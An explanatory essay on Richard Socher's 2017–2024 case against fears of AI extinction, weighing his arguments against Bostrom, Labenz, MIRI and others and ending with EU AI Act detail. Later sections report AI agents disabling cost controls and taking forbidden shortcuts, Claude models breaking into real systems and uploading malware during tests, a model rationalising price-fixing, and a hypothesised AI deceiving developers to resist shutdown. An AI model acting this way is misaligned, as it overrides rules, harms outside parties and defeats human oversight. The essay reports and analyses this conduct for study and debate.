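# Richard Socher's case against fears of AI extinction, 2023–2024

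## Who Richard Socher is and what he said up to the end of 2023

Richard Socher, born in Dresden, Germany, in 1983, is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on artificial intelligence, mainly on software that handles human language. In interviews in 2023 and 2024 he argued that AI will not wipe out humanity, that scenarios in which it does are science fiction, and that fear of them distracts people from harms AI already causes. He had been making parts of this case since 2017.

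Socher was on Fei-Fei Li's team that built ImageNet in 2009, a database of labelled pictures used to train and test image recognition. In 2014 he finished his doctorate at Stanford and co-wrote GloVe, a method for turning each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. That year he also gave up the prospect of an assistant professorship at Princeton to found an AI start-up, MetaMind, according to a short biography in *Aufbruch in eine neue Zeit* (2023), a special issue of the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. The software company Salesforce bought MetaMind in 2016 and made him its chief scientist. He left in 2020 to start You.com, a search engine that answers questions with AI-written text. He also co-founded AIX Ventures, a fund that invests in AI companies.

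So he had a financial stake in AI throughout the period, and rules that slowed the technology down could have cost him money. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it is weak evidence against them, since several people who signed public warnings about extinction also ran AI companies.

### Some terms

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people would not count if the survivors could recover. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. There are no past cases to calculate it from, so people rely on judgement. Two people's estimates may differ only because they have different time spans in mind.

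Much of Socher's later argument depends on how a language model learns. Engineers cut a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have got a higher probability. The quantity that training raises or lowers is called the objective function. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and training lowers it. Researchers often report this as perplexity, which is e raised to that average. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1.

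Chatbots go through more training than this. In the procedure Handelsblatt outlined for ChatGPT, people first correct sample answers, then rank several answers to the same question from best to worst. A second model is trained to predict those rankings, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the second model predicts people would rank highly. A finished chatbot is thus trained on more than one objective function, and "it only predicts the next word" describes the first stage of its training better than the whole.

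### "No credible research path": 2017 and 2018

The earliest statement of Socher's position comes from his years at Salesforce. Elon Musk was warning the public about AI, and Lashinsky (2017) presented Socher as a counterpoint to Musk in a *Fortune* column, *Why At Least One AI Expert Isn’t Worried About AI taking Over*. Socher said there was no reason "right now" to worry about self-conscious algorithms "that set their own goals and go crazy", because there was "no credible research path, currently, towards that". He was more concerned about the prejudices of the people who build AI and their lack of diversity.

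Lashinsky called this as strong a declaration as a scientist can make, but it seems rather weaker than that. Socher twice limited the claim to the present, with "right now" and "currently", so it described what researchers knew how to do in October 2017 and could later become false. It also applied only to AI that is conscious of itself and chooses its own goals. He did not address whether a system could do great damage while pursuing a goal that people had given it.

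Three months later, Socher made the argument at length under his own name in *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task*, a commentary for *Fortune* (Socher, 2018). He wrote that new technology had brought waves of fear since the Industrial Revolution. People were unsure what AI could do, he argued, because it was at an early stage, and glitches and inflated expectations made the confusion worse. He wrote that Musk exploited that confusion while putting powerful AI into Tesla's cars. Socher's central claim was that "no credible research today" supported the doomsday scenarios. He called them "compelling fictions", like the *Terminator* films he had enjoyed as a boy, and argued that they drew attention away from existing threats.

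The threat he had in mind was bias. An AI system picks up whatever prejudice its training data contains, and because the same system then makes its decision millions of times over, the prejudice spreads further than any one person's could. He expected this to matter most in hiring, lending, the courts and medicine. And he had cases to point to:

- an AI judge in a beauty contest that favoured light-skinned contestants;
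- a Google algorithm that labelled black faces as gorillas;
- a system for screening résumés that preferred European-American names to African-American ones;
- a system that linked male names with careers, mathematics and science, and female names with art.

To reduce bias in AI, he proposed openness about where data comes from, models whose workings people can inspect, human "AI monitors" who check inputs and outputs, and a wider mix of people in the field. He cited figures from the education group Code.org showing that Black, Latin, American Indian and Native Pacific Islander students together made up only 17% of computer science majors. He thought it was possible to build an AI less biased than its makers, even if curing billions of people of prejudice might be infeasible.

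Socher's point about bias is well supported, but he did not show that worry about extinction is a distraction from it. He gave no example of that worry taking money, researchers or political attention away from work on bias, and people can work on both. He also did not support his other premise, that no credible research backed the scenarios. He named Musk and the *Terminator* but did not discuss anyone's research. He did not address *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, until the two men met in 2023.

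### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In early 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the audience for AI, Socher talked mostly about search. At the DLD conference in Munich in January, he discussed competing with Google, users' control over what they see, and chatbots' tendency to make things up, which AI researchers call hallucination. In *The Goal Is to Be the Best Search Engine for You*, DLD's write-up of that backstage interview, he promises fixes such as confidence meters and advises users to check the cited links in the meantime, but extinction does not come up.

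In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter (the "pause letter") calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before. During the pause, AI labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance. The proposal was narrower than many people assumed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not have stopped AI research in general or affected products already on the market.

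When Perrigo (2023) reported on the open letter for *Time* in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. *Time* could not confirm that every signature was genuine, and the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared on the list and then disappeared. The charge of distraction fits the signatories badly, because they raised present harms alongside distant ones, worrying about propaganda and lost jobs in the same passage as machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

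On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second text, a single sentence known as the extinction statement. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no policy and did not describe how extinction might happen. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the initial number of signatories at more than 350. This time the organisers had confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

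Like Socher, the linguist Emily Bender saw a diversion. Goudarzi quoted her accusing "AI bros" of crying monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and the spread of bias. She was accusing the industry, while Socher, who ran an AI company, made nearly the same complaint about the people who wanted to restrain it.

### The conversation with Nick Bostrom

Socher responded directly to the extinction statement a month later. The Handelsblatt journalist Thomas Jahn interviewed him together with Bostrom, who then led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, for the weekend issue of 30 June 2023. Early in 2024, Socher recalled on *Amazing Answers*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he and Bostrom had spoken English. The newspaper printed the interview in German, so English quotations from it are translated back from the German.

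Asked whether he had signed, Socher said "Of course not." He said that so many petitions land on one's desk, and that some AI experts sign them while others find them annoying. He added that Bostrom's scenarios, such as the one with the paperclips, were highly unlikely. That is a weak reason not to sign, because the signatories had not endorsed the paperclip scenario or any other, and a person could think it silly and still want governments to take the risk of extinction seriously.

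Jahn asked Bostrom about the six-month moratorium proposed in the pause letter. Bostrom was torn and had not signed the letter. He said that slowing down at a critical moment might be useful, and that the most dangerous course would be twenty labs and countries racing for the finishing line. But he did not see what would follow the six months, and he thought it possible, though unlikely, that AI would become taboo and end up banned, which he considered an existential risk in itself. Socher then said that governments should regulate particular uses of AI, not AI in general. He thought limiting the number of parameters made as little sense as slowing down the internet or computer chips so that an AI could not think so fast. These views make it hard to imagine him signing the pause letter, but Jahn did not ask whether he had, and Socher did not mention it.

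The rest of the conversation is the fullest record of his views from 2023. He began by conceding that caution about new technology makes sense, and that if the inventors of the combustion engine had thought about the climate, there might have been electric cars sooner. But he did not believe in the existential risks Bostrom described, which he called "an unnecessary fear" that distracted from the real problems. Bostrom answered that some problems are near and others far off but large, and that humanity has to work on both, just as different people work on cancer drugs, road accidents and world peace. This was the gap in the 2018 commentary, and Socher did not fill it. He replied that he could write a cool book about time travel or a cloak of invisibility and think through all the problems they would cause, but it would still be science fiction. Bostrom made the stronger argument when he responded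 that nobody is building time machines, whereas companies were putting billions into AI and fighting over talent and chips.

They got further with Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, in which people give a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI isn't hostile to humans, but it gathers resources and machines and persuades people to help until the world produces nothing but paperclips. Socher found this full of holes, like a badly written screenplay. He asked how a machine could be clever enough to carry out such complicated intermediate steps but too stupid to know that somebody has to buy the paperclips, why a company would hand over the resources and computing power, and why nobody could switch it off.

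Only some of these objections are convincing. A machine could know that its owners want to sell paperclips and still keep making more, if its goal is to make paperclips rather than sell them. The practical questions about who supplies the machine's power and who can switch it off are stronger. Bostrom replied that paperclips stand in for almost any goal. More computing power or intelligence would help an AI whatever its goal, so it has a reason to acquire them. For the same reason, it might deceive its developers about its abilities so that they don't modify it or shut it down. This explains why a machine might resist being switched off, but doesn't show that it would succeed.

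Socher also made an economic argument that he had not used in 2017 or 2018. He said that nobody works on AI that chooses its own goals, because nobody would make money from it. His example was a superintelligent car that drives off by itself to watch the sunset, which he thought nobody would pay for. Bostrom said that many investors would gladly make machines superintelligent if they could, and that many research labs aimed to do so. The two were partly discussing different kinds of AI. Socher meant an AI with wishes of its own, while Bostrom was worried about one that pursues an assigned goal too well, and customers do pay for machines that are good at reaching assigned goals.

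Socher then turned to language models. He said they do not even have a complete idea of what a word is; they work with tokens and learn interesting things about the world by predicting the next one. He asked whether such a model would exterminate humanity to make sure that the next word is always "aaaa", and answered that language models do not do this "and never will". In 2017 he had qualified his claim as one about the current state of research. He was now making an unqualified claim about what a type of system could ever do, which needs a much stronger argument. He gave a longer version of this argument on the 2024 podcast.

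For some years, Socher had also had a wager with one of OpenAI's founders over whether artificial general intelligence, AI able to learn any intellectual task a human can, would arrive by 2027. To meet their agreed tests, a robot must do all the housework, including sorting the socks, and an AI must solve an open problem in mathematics and translate a book as well as a human translator. In mid-2023 Socher thought AI might pass the translation test and expected it to help mathematicians find new ideas. But he thought that inventing a whole new field of mathematics to solve an open problem would be difficult, and that the robot was a long way off. Bostrom called 2027 very ambitious but said he would take forecasts of less than ten years seriously, and he saw no sign of progress slowing. Socher compared such forecasts with earlier ones about self-driving and flying cars, and said we typically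 anticipate the wrong things. That is a fair warning about forecasters, but it also applies to confident predictions that something will never happen.

Near the end he said that fears about AI are mostly fears of other people, who might misuse a new tool for their own advantage, and that in many ways AI "holds up a mirror" to us. He had closed the 2018 commentary with the same image. In October 2023, a month after *Time* put him on its list of leading figures in AI, he gave a talk at the TEDAI conference titled *Why AI is humanity's mirror*. TED described it as being about the ingenuity and the flaws that AI reflects back at people.

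## Why he put the probability of extinction at almost zero

Socher gave the fullest defence of his view on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, hosted by Nathan Labenz. Two of his remarks date the conversation to early 2024: he said he had met Bostrom "last year", and he was looking forward to the television series *3 Body Problem*, which Netflix released that March. The published transcript attributes one of Labenz's speeches to Socher, which makes Socher seem undecided. At 56:49, it is Labenz who professes "radical uncertainty", gives a range of 5 to 95% for AI becoming the dominant force in the world, and ends by asking Socher why he is so confident.

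Socher answered that P(doom) "is still 0". His idea of doom included a future in which "humanity is like cats and dogs at the whims of some AI", so he was ruling out a permanent loss of control as well as extinction. He gave five arguments, some much stronger than others.

### What calm evidence can prove

Socher first argued that P(doom) should be a posterior probability, which is what a person believes after seeing the evidence, though it sounds like a prior, which is what they believe beforehand. He said of the evidence that "none of that data suggests doom". One of his examples was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI at first held back as too dangerous to release. Far more powerful models had come out since, and he had seen no apocalypse, or even a huge change in online disinformation.

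Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Let p be the prior probability of catastrophe, a the probability of seeing calm evidence if catastrophe is coming, and b the probability of seeing it if catastrophe is not coming. The posterior is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a person starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe and, for simplicity, assumes that calm is certain if no catastrophe is coming, so b is 1. If calm is 90% likely when catastrophe is coming, the posterior is 0.045 / 0.995, or about 4.5%, barely lower than before. If calm is only 10% likely when catastrophe is coming, the posterior is 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.5%. Lowering the probability from 5% to one in a million would require calm to have only about one chance in 50,000 when catastrophe is coming.

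The dispute is therefore over whether warning signs should have appeared by 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has studied the control of superintelligence for two decades. Its 2025 essay *The Problem* argues that many of the relevant problems do not arise in systems too weak to be dangerous. If so, an absence of warning signs is nearly as likely whether or not AI will become an extinction threat, and Socher's data are little evidence against one. But by the same reasoning, those data can't support MIRI's position either. Its leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively, and if quiet years are little evidence against that estimate, it must rest almost entirely on theory.

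An estimate of extinction risk also depends on the probability one starts with. There is no standard method for calculating P(doom) (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025), and estimates vary widely. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Socher's, but also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The physicist Michael Nielsen rejects giving a probability at all. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make, and that quoting a probability encourages fatalism. Socher never said what prior he started with. Someone who starts at one in a million can stay there after a few years without a catastrophe,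 but their confidence comes from that starting estimate rather than from those years.

### The letter A

Socher then argued from the way language models learn. To continue the phrase "I was in New York City and driving north to", a model has to give Boston or Montreal a higher probability than Miami, and so it picks up some geography. Training lowers the model's perplexity. In principle, it could reach the lowest possible perplexity by wiping out humanity and printing the letter A forever, because with no one left to write anything else, it could predict every next letter with probability 1. Socher called it "so absurd" to think that a language model would come to plan that many steps around its task. He had earlier put a shorter version of the argument to Bostrom.

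The mechanics of the first stage of training support Socher's argument. People wrote the text before the model trained on it, so the model's predictions cannot change the next token. A parameter change that made the model inclined to tamper with the world would therefore not lower its error, and training would not favour it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a technical study of how to use predictors safely, concedes this but points out that training on old text neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking account of its own influence, because the case never comes up. It is therefore an open question what the model will do once people act on its predictions. For example, if traders follow its forecast that share prices will fall, they will sell and make the forecast come true. A system that looked for forecasts of that kind would be steering the world towards predictable states,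 and "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". This is very nearly the letter A scenario that Socher called absurd a year later. The study considers such behaviour plausible and dangerous, but does not assume that models will generally behave this way.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an earlier, small-scale test. A learner had to guess two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable on the next round, and so easier to guess. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Learners then often guessed above 0.5, because the loop selected for results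 over a longer period. In a simulated news recommender, the same loop produced faster and larger shifts in users' interests. These were toy systems, but the researchers had changed only the training procedure, not the objective function.

That limits what Socher can conclude from an objective function alone. This limit matters more for products than for raw language models, because developers also train products with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a reward when the results are good. Krueger and colleagues note that developers using this method usually want the system to change its surroundings. Socher was probably right about a system that only predicts existing text, but companies were already selling systems also trained with reinforcement learning.

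### Goals that people assign

Socher also repeated the economic argument he had put to Bostrom, that nobody works on AI that sets its own goals because "that doesn't make anyone any money". This time he added that there was little research because there were no customers, and that without research progress it was very hard to predict when such a system would arrive.

His definitions make this argument look stronger than it is. When Labenz asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), Socher said he had long taken the term to mean a superintelligence that was conscious and self-aware, could set its own goals and was more intelligent than all human beings. He said people had since loosened the definition, partly for marketing. Under what he called a pragmatic definition, AGI would exist once AI could automate 80% of jobs to 80% effectiveness. He thought it "not crazy" to expect that level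 of automation for jobs done entirely on a computer, and agreed with those who expected AI to automate much repetitive work within a few years. He thought plumbers and roofers were safe for longer, because nobody was recording their work as training data.

Socher reserved the word "superintelligence" for AI that sets its own goals. In his view, a system whose objective function was just to reduce perplexity would never qualify, because it had not set that goal itself. Nor would an AI that outperformed all of humanity at science, war and business on somebody's orders. It follows almost by definition that nobody is building a superintelligence, but this does not address the concerns of people who fear such a capable AI under another name.

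They fear it because of what an assigned goal can require. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since both require a system to notice obstacles and get around them. The chess program Stockfish needs no human-like desires to change its plan when an opponent interferes and keep playing to win. For a system with a long task in the real world, people who try to correct it or switch it off can be obstacles too, as Bostrom argued with his paperclip example. Labenz found that the AI agents he tried, programs that carry out a task in many steps, rarely misunderstood the goal or drifted from it. They failed through lack of competence, which he expected to improve. He thought the danger might come from "prompted agency", in which models prompt other models, without any intrinsic agency.

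The best scholarly support for Socher's view is Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad argues that even if power would help an AI with many different goals, it doesn't follow that many AIs would pursue power or, if they did, that they would pursue enough of it to cause an existential catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

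Thorstad also disputes the mathematical version of the argument that AI would resist shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of distributing rewards over the states of a simple model world, the best course tends to keep options open. Shutdown leaves an agent in one state for ever, so most agents would avoid it. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. If a sophisticated machine would recognise that Dreamland's size is no reason to enter it, then counting options is also a poor guide to whether it would resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that the argument must cover the particular situations in which an AI's actions would lead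 to existential catastrophe, and that experiments so far fall well short of showing resistance there.

Thorstad's argument is weaker when it comes to current language models. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving good moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how it will act during a task. According to its maker, Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then rationalised doing it in a business test.

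### What AI agents did in 2026

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven workplace computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. The rules forbade the shortcut in most versions of the tasks. In one task, a cost control was about to end a training run, and the agent could either save the work and ask for an extension or disable the control. Agents took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the approved route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling agents that success was critical made no comparable difference. People had assigned the goal, and agents broke the rules more often when they could not achieve it any other way. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that this need not involve any strategy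 against human interests.

In September 2026, Anthropic published more serious evidence, an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find hidden information on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic identified two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to do harm to finish the task.

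It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository, where 15 systems installed it. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that everything was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated repeat, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI is dangerous only if it sets its own goals.

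The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Except for some that tried to abandon the exercise, the models kept trying to solve it. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. One model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, although in most re-runs it continued. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe. Anthropic has an interest in such findings because it was investigating its own product, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate too. Even on the worst reading, the models did harm in pursuit of a goal but did not seek lasting power over anybody.

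Someone using Bayes' rule should still take notice, because there is now worrying evidence that Socher did not have in 2024. If incidents like these are twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, they raise a 5% estimate of catastrophe to about 9.5%. If they are equally likely in both, because immature technology produces unreliable systems either way, the estimate does not change.

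### Intelligence and power

Socher also disputed the idea that a clever enough AI could talk people into anything, even into killing each other. He joked that if the most intelligent people always ruled, the world would not have the politicians it has.

Labenz had already answered this with a point he credited to Geoffrey Hinton, that humans dominate the earth because they have better ideas than other animals and can reason, plan and make tools. Politicians and professors differ very little in ability compared with people and cats or dogs, the comparison Socher himself used to describe doom. Machines might also have other advantages. MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes just means connecting ten times as many chips. Nielsen adds that whoever can create one artificial John von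 Neumann, the mathematician, can produce an army of them. Politicians' advantage over professors is largely in numbers and organisation, which software that people can copy could have too.

None of this makes an AI all-powerful, and Nielsen, who takes the risk seriously, gives Socher some support on this point. Nobody could work out that human bodies run on DNA by thought alone, without observation. If an AI's plan depended on facts of that kind, it would need experiments, equipment and time, and people would have chances to notice. Socher could also have argued that AI had gained no power from the superhuman skills he listed, such as translating a hundred languages and forecasting the weather better than any person. But those skills are narrow, and Hinton worries about planning and reasoning in general.

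### Adding up unlikely scenarios

Socher had read about how AI might cause extinction and talked to some of the people who worried about it, but found only "fantastical sci-fi scenarios". These included engineered viruses and grey goo, a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. He said the science was not yet advanced enough for such scenarios.

Nielsen gives three reasons why these scenarios sound vague. A convincing step-by-step route to extinction would itself be dangerous, so responsible people leave out the steps. A convincing argument would also lead people to prevent the disaster it describes. And any route a human can describe in detail does not need superhuman intelligence, so the routes that do need it have to stay vague. The vagueness is therefore only weak evidence against the risk, and it is not evidence for the risk either. Nielsen says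 the same obstacles to a convincing argument would exist if the worries were "total baloney", and he does not think the arguments on either side are very good.

Labenz agreed that each crazy scenario was extremely unlikely, but objected that there were a great many of them. He compared their total probability to an integral, the area under a curve, which can be substantial even when the curve falls towards zero. If there were 1,000 independent scenarios, each with one chance in 100,000, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%.

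The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each scenario. At one in a billion each, the same thousand scenarios come to only one in a million. It also depends on whether the scenarios are independent. If nearly all of them require an AI that can escape human control, a proof that no such AI is possible would rule out nearly all of them at once. Labenz had therefore shown that Socher could not get to zero by dismissing scenarios one at a time, but not that the risk was high.

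"You're right," Socher said. He would rather not rule anything out, so perhaps he should say "10 to the minus whatever, a tiny, tiny number". He never gave the exponent, which matters a great deal because 10 to the minus 2 is 1%, a figure plenty of worried people would accept, while 10 to the minus 9 is one in a billion. As an example, he described an alien species that turns up some time in the next five billion years with its own AI and destroys us. He was conceding only that strange things can happen over a very long time, whereas Labenz had been asking about the AI that people on Earth were already building.

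## What he wanted done instead: misuse, regulation and research money

Given his tiny estimate of the risk, Socher said on The Cognitive Revolution that "a couple of researchers" could keep thinking about extinction scenarios, and maybe about ways to prevent them. He objected to spending billions of dollars on the subject, or taking up much of the attention of a public "already scared of any kind of technology". He gave no figure for spending at the time.

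Whether he is right depends on how small the probability of extinction is, and he left out the exponent. Suppose that $1 billion of research would lower that probability by a hundredth of its value, and that only the eight billion or so people alive today count. If the probability is 1%, the research saves 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. At one in a million, it saves 80 lives at $12.5 million each, roughly the value US regulators place on a life when they judge a safety rule. At one in a billion, the cost is $12.5 billion per life, and Socher is plainly right. The hundredth is a guess, because nobody knows how much risk the research would remove.

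### Vacuum tubes, the ARPANET and novels

Socher also thought research on countermeasures would be wasted even if the danger were real, because it would come too early. He imagined people in the days when computers ran on glass vacuum tubes planning to stop a rogue machine by breaking its tubes. Later computers had no tubes, so the plan would have been useless.

This is a good argument against countermeasures that depend on one kind of hardware. It is much weaker against general reasoning, such as Bostrom's point that more computing power would help an AI whatever its goal. AI also changed less in the years before the interview than the analogy requires. GPT-2's objective was "simply to predict the next word", according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and Socher used the same objective to explain the language models of 2024. His own early research is a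 counterexample of a sort because it remained relevant, although it aimed to make AI more capable rather than safer. In 2018 his team at Salesforce proposed a single model that would handle every language task by answering questions. Reviewers rejected the paper, but he told Labenz that OpenAI cited it in its work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

He said that none of the engineers working in the 1970s on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, realised that a foreign power might one day interfere in elections through social media. He concluded that most attempts to predict threats are not very useful.

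The same history can also support an argument for working on safety earlier. The ARPANET connected a few institutions that mostly trusted each other, and its basic protocols had no built-in encryption or reliable way to verify a sender. Engineers have been adding these ever since, and criminals still forge emails. People could have seen the value of verifying senders without foreseeing a particular crime. Socher is right that some harms would have come anyway, since better security would not have stopped foreign governments from posting propaganda. But if the people who knew the network best missed its dangers, it is only mildly reassuring when an AI expert sees none in AI.

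His last comparison was with past panics. He recommended the Pessimists Archive, a Twitter account that collects old alarms about new technology, and mentioned fears of novels, newspapers, the internet and Wi-Fi. This is a fair reason not to treat public fear as evidence of danger. But the collection is a badly skewed guide to how often warnings are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that proved right. It also leaves out harms that inventors overlooked, such as the combustion engine's effect on the climate, which Socher had raised with Bostrom. He told Labenz that AI would be a bigger step in productivity than agriculture, the steam engine, electricity or the internet. If AI's benefits differ that much from those of earlier technologies, their record is weaker evidence about its harms.

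### The risks he accepted

Socher agreed with Bengio "and others" on a list of three threats: intentional misuse, accidental misuse and loss of control. He said that intentional misuse was obviously real and that the danger was mostly "people using more and more powerful tools against other people". He did not discuss accidental misuse, and he saw no prospect of loss of control leading to extinction. His agreement with Bengio was limited, since Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

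Socher's near-zero estimate of P(doom) is harder to defend once misuse is accepted as a real risk. Labenz also put misuse first, but he pointed out that some people want to kill everyone and that more powerful tools make them a bigger problem. He mentioned ChaosGPT, a 2023 AI agent whose user had told it to destroy humanity. A catastrophe that a person ordered would still count towards P(doom), and Socher's arguments about perplexity and self-chosen goals don't apply to it.

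He also named problems that AI was already causing or making worse. Models pick up racism and sexism from the web, as he had warned in 2018. He said people should have stopped trusting photographs when Photoshop arrived, and would sadly have to start worrying about video and voices too. He expected countries to settle some of these questions differently, as they already do with free speech. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial, while the United States does not.

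His main remedy for misuse was open research, which he thought would help people understand the threats and find the best responses. It probably would, but anyone, including the people he was worried about, can download an openly published model and often strip out its safeguards. He did not say which models, if any, he would keep closed.

### GPT-2's delayed release

Socher cited GPT-2 as a case where the fears were greater than the harm. The case is useful because OpenAI published both its fears and what happened next. In February 2019 it announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but released only a much smaller version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It called holding back the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

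Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outside researchers had replicated some or all of the work, which limited what the delay could achieve. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the full model added little. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

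The early alarm about GPT-2 looks excessive. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Still, it is an odd example for Socher to use against fear of extinction, because OpenAI was worried about misuse, a category of risk he himself called real. The gradual release also involved no government and delayed one model by nine months. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended it as practice for situations with higher stakes.

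### European law

Socher complained that in Europe "sci-fi scenarios have gotten so much weight in legislation". He said the United States tends to wait for a harm and a lawsuit, while Europe legislates to prevent the harm, and he thought both approaches had reasonable origins. But he believed Europe was slowing itself down by trying to outlaw or over-regulate models above a certain number of parameters.

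The EU's AI Act has no such limit. Its threshold, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, is a total of 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, during a model's training. A model above the threshold is still legal, but the law presumes that it has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A provider can contest this by showing that its model poses no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The number of parameters is one of several criteria the Commission weighs when it designates a model individually, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*.

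The difference matters because computation depends on data as well as size. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 400 billion at about 4 trillion. GPT-2 would have needed more than a quadrillion.

Socher's dislike of crude cut-offs still has some merit, since better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computation. The law's drafters knew this and wrote in the explanatory recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, that computation is one approximation among several and that the threshold should change with the technology.

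His claim about the influence of apocalyptic fears was better supported. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a hostile account of the law, cites a 2025 interview with Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's drafting. Mazzini said that ChatGPT's arrival created enormous time pressure and fed "apocalyptic scenarios", and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to a nearly finished text. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address (ANSA, 2023), though the statement came from AI developers and academics rather than a film.

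Most of the EU's AI Act, including its high-risk categories, predates the rush over general-purpose models. The European Commission published the first draft in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. According to the Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, the law bans practices such as social scoring and sets stricter rules for high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers. This is close to the use-by-use regulation Socher asked for in 2023, and it covers hiring and lending, where he warned about bias.

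Amendments in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for many systems and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But they did not change the rules for general-purpose models, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate those models, restrict them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

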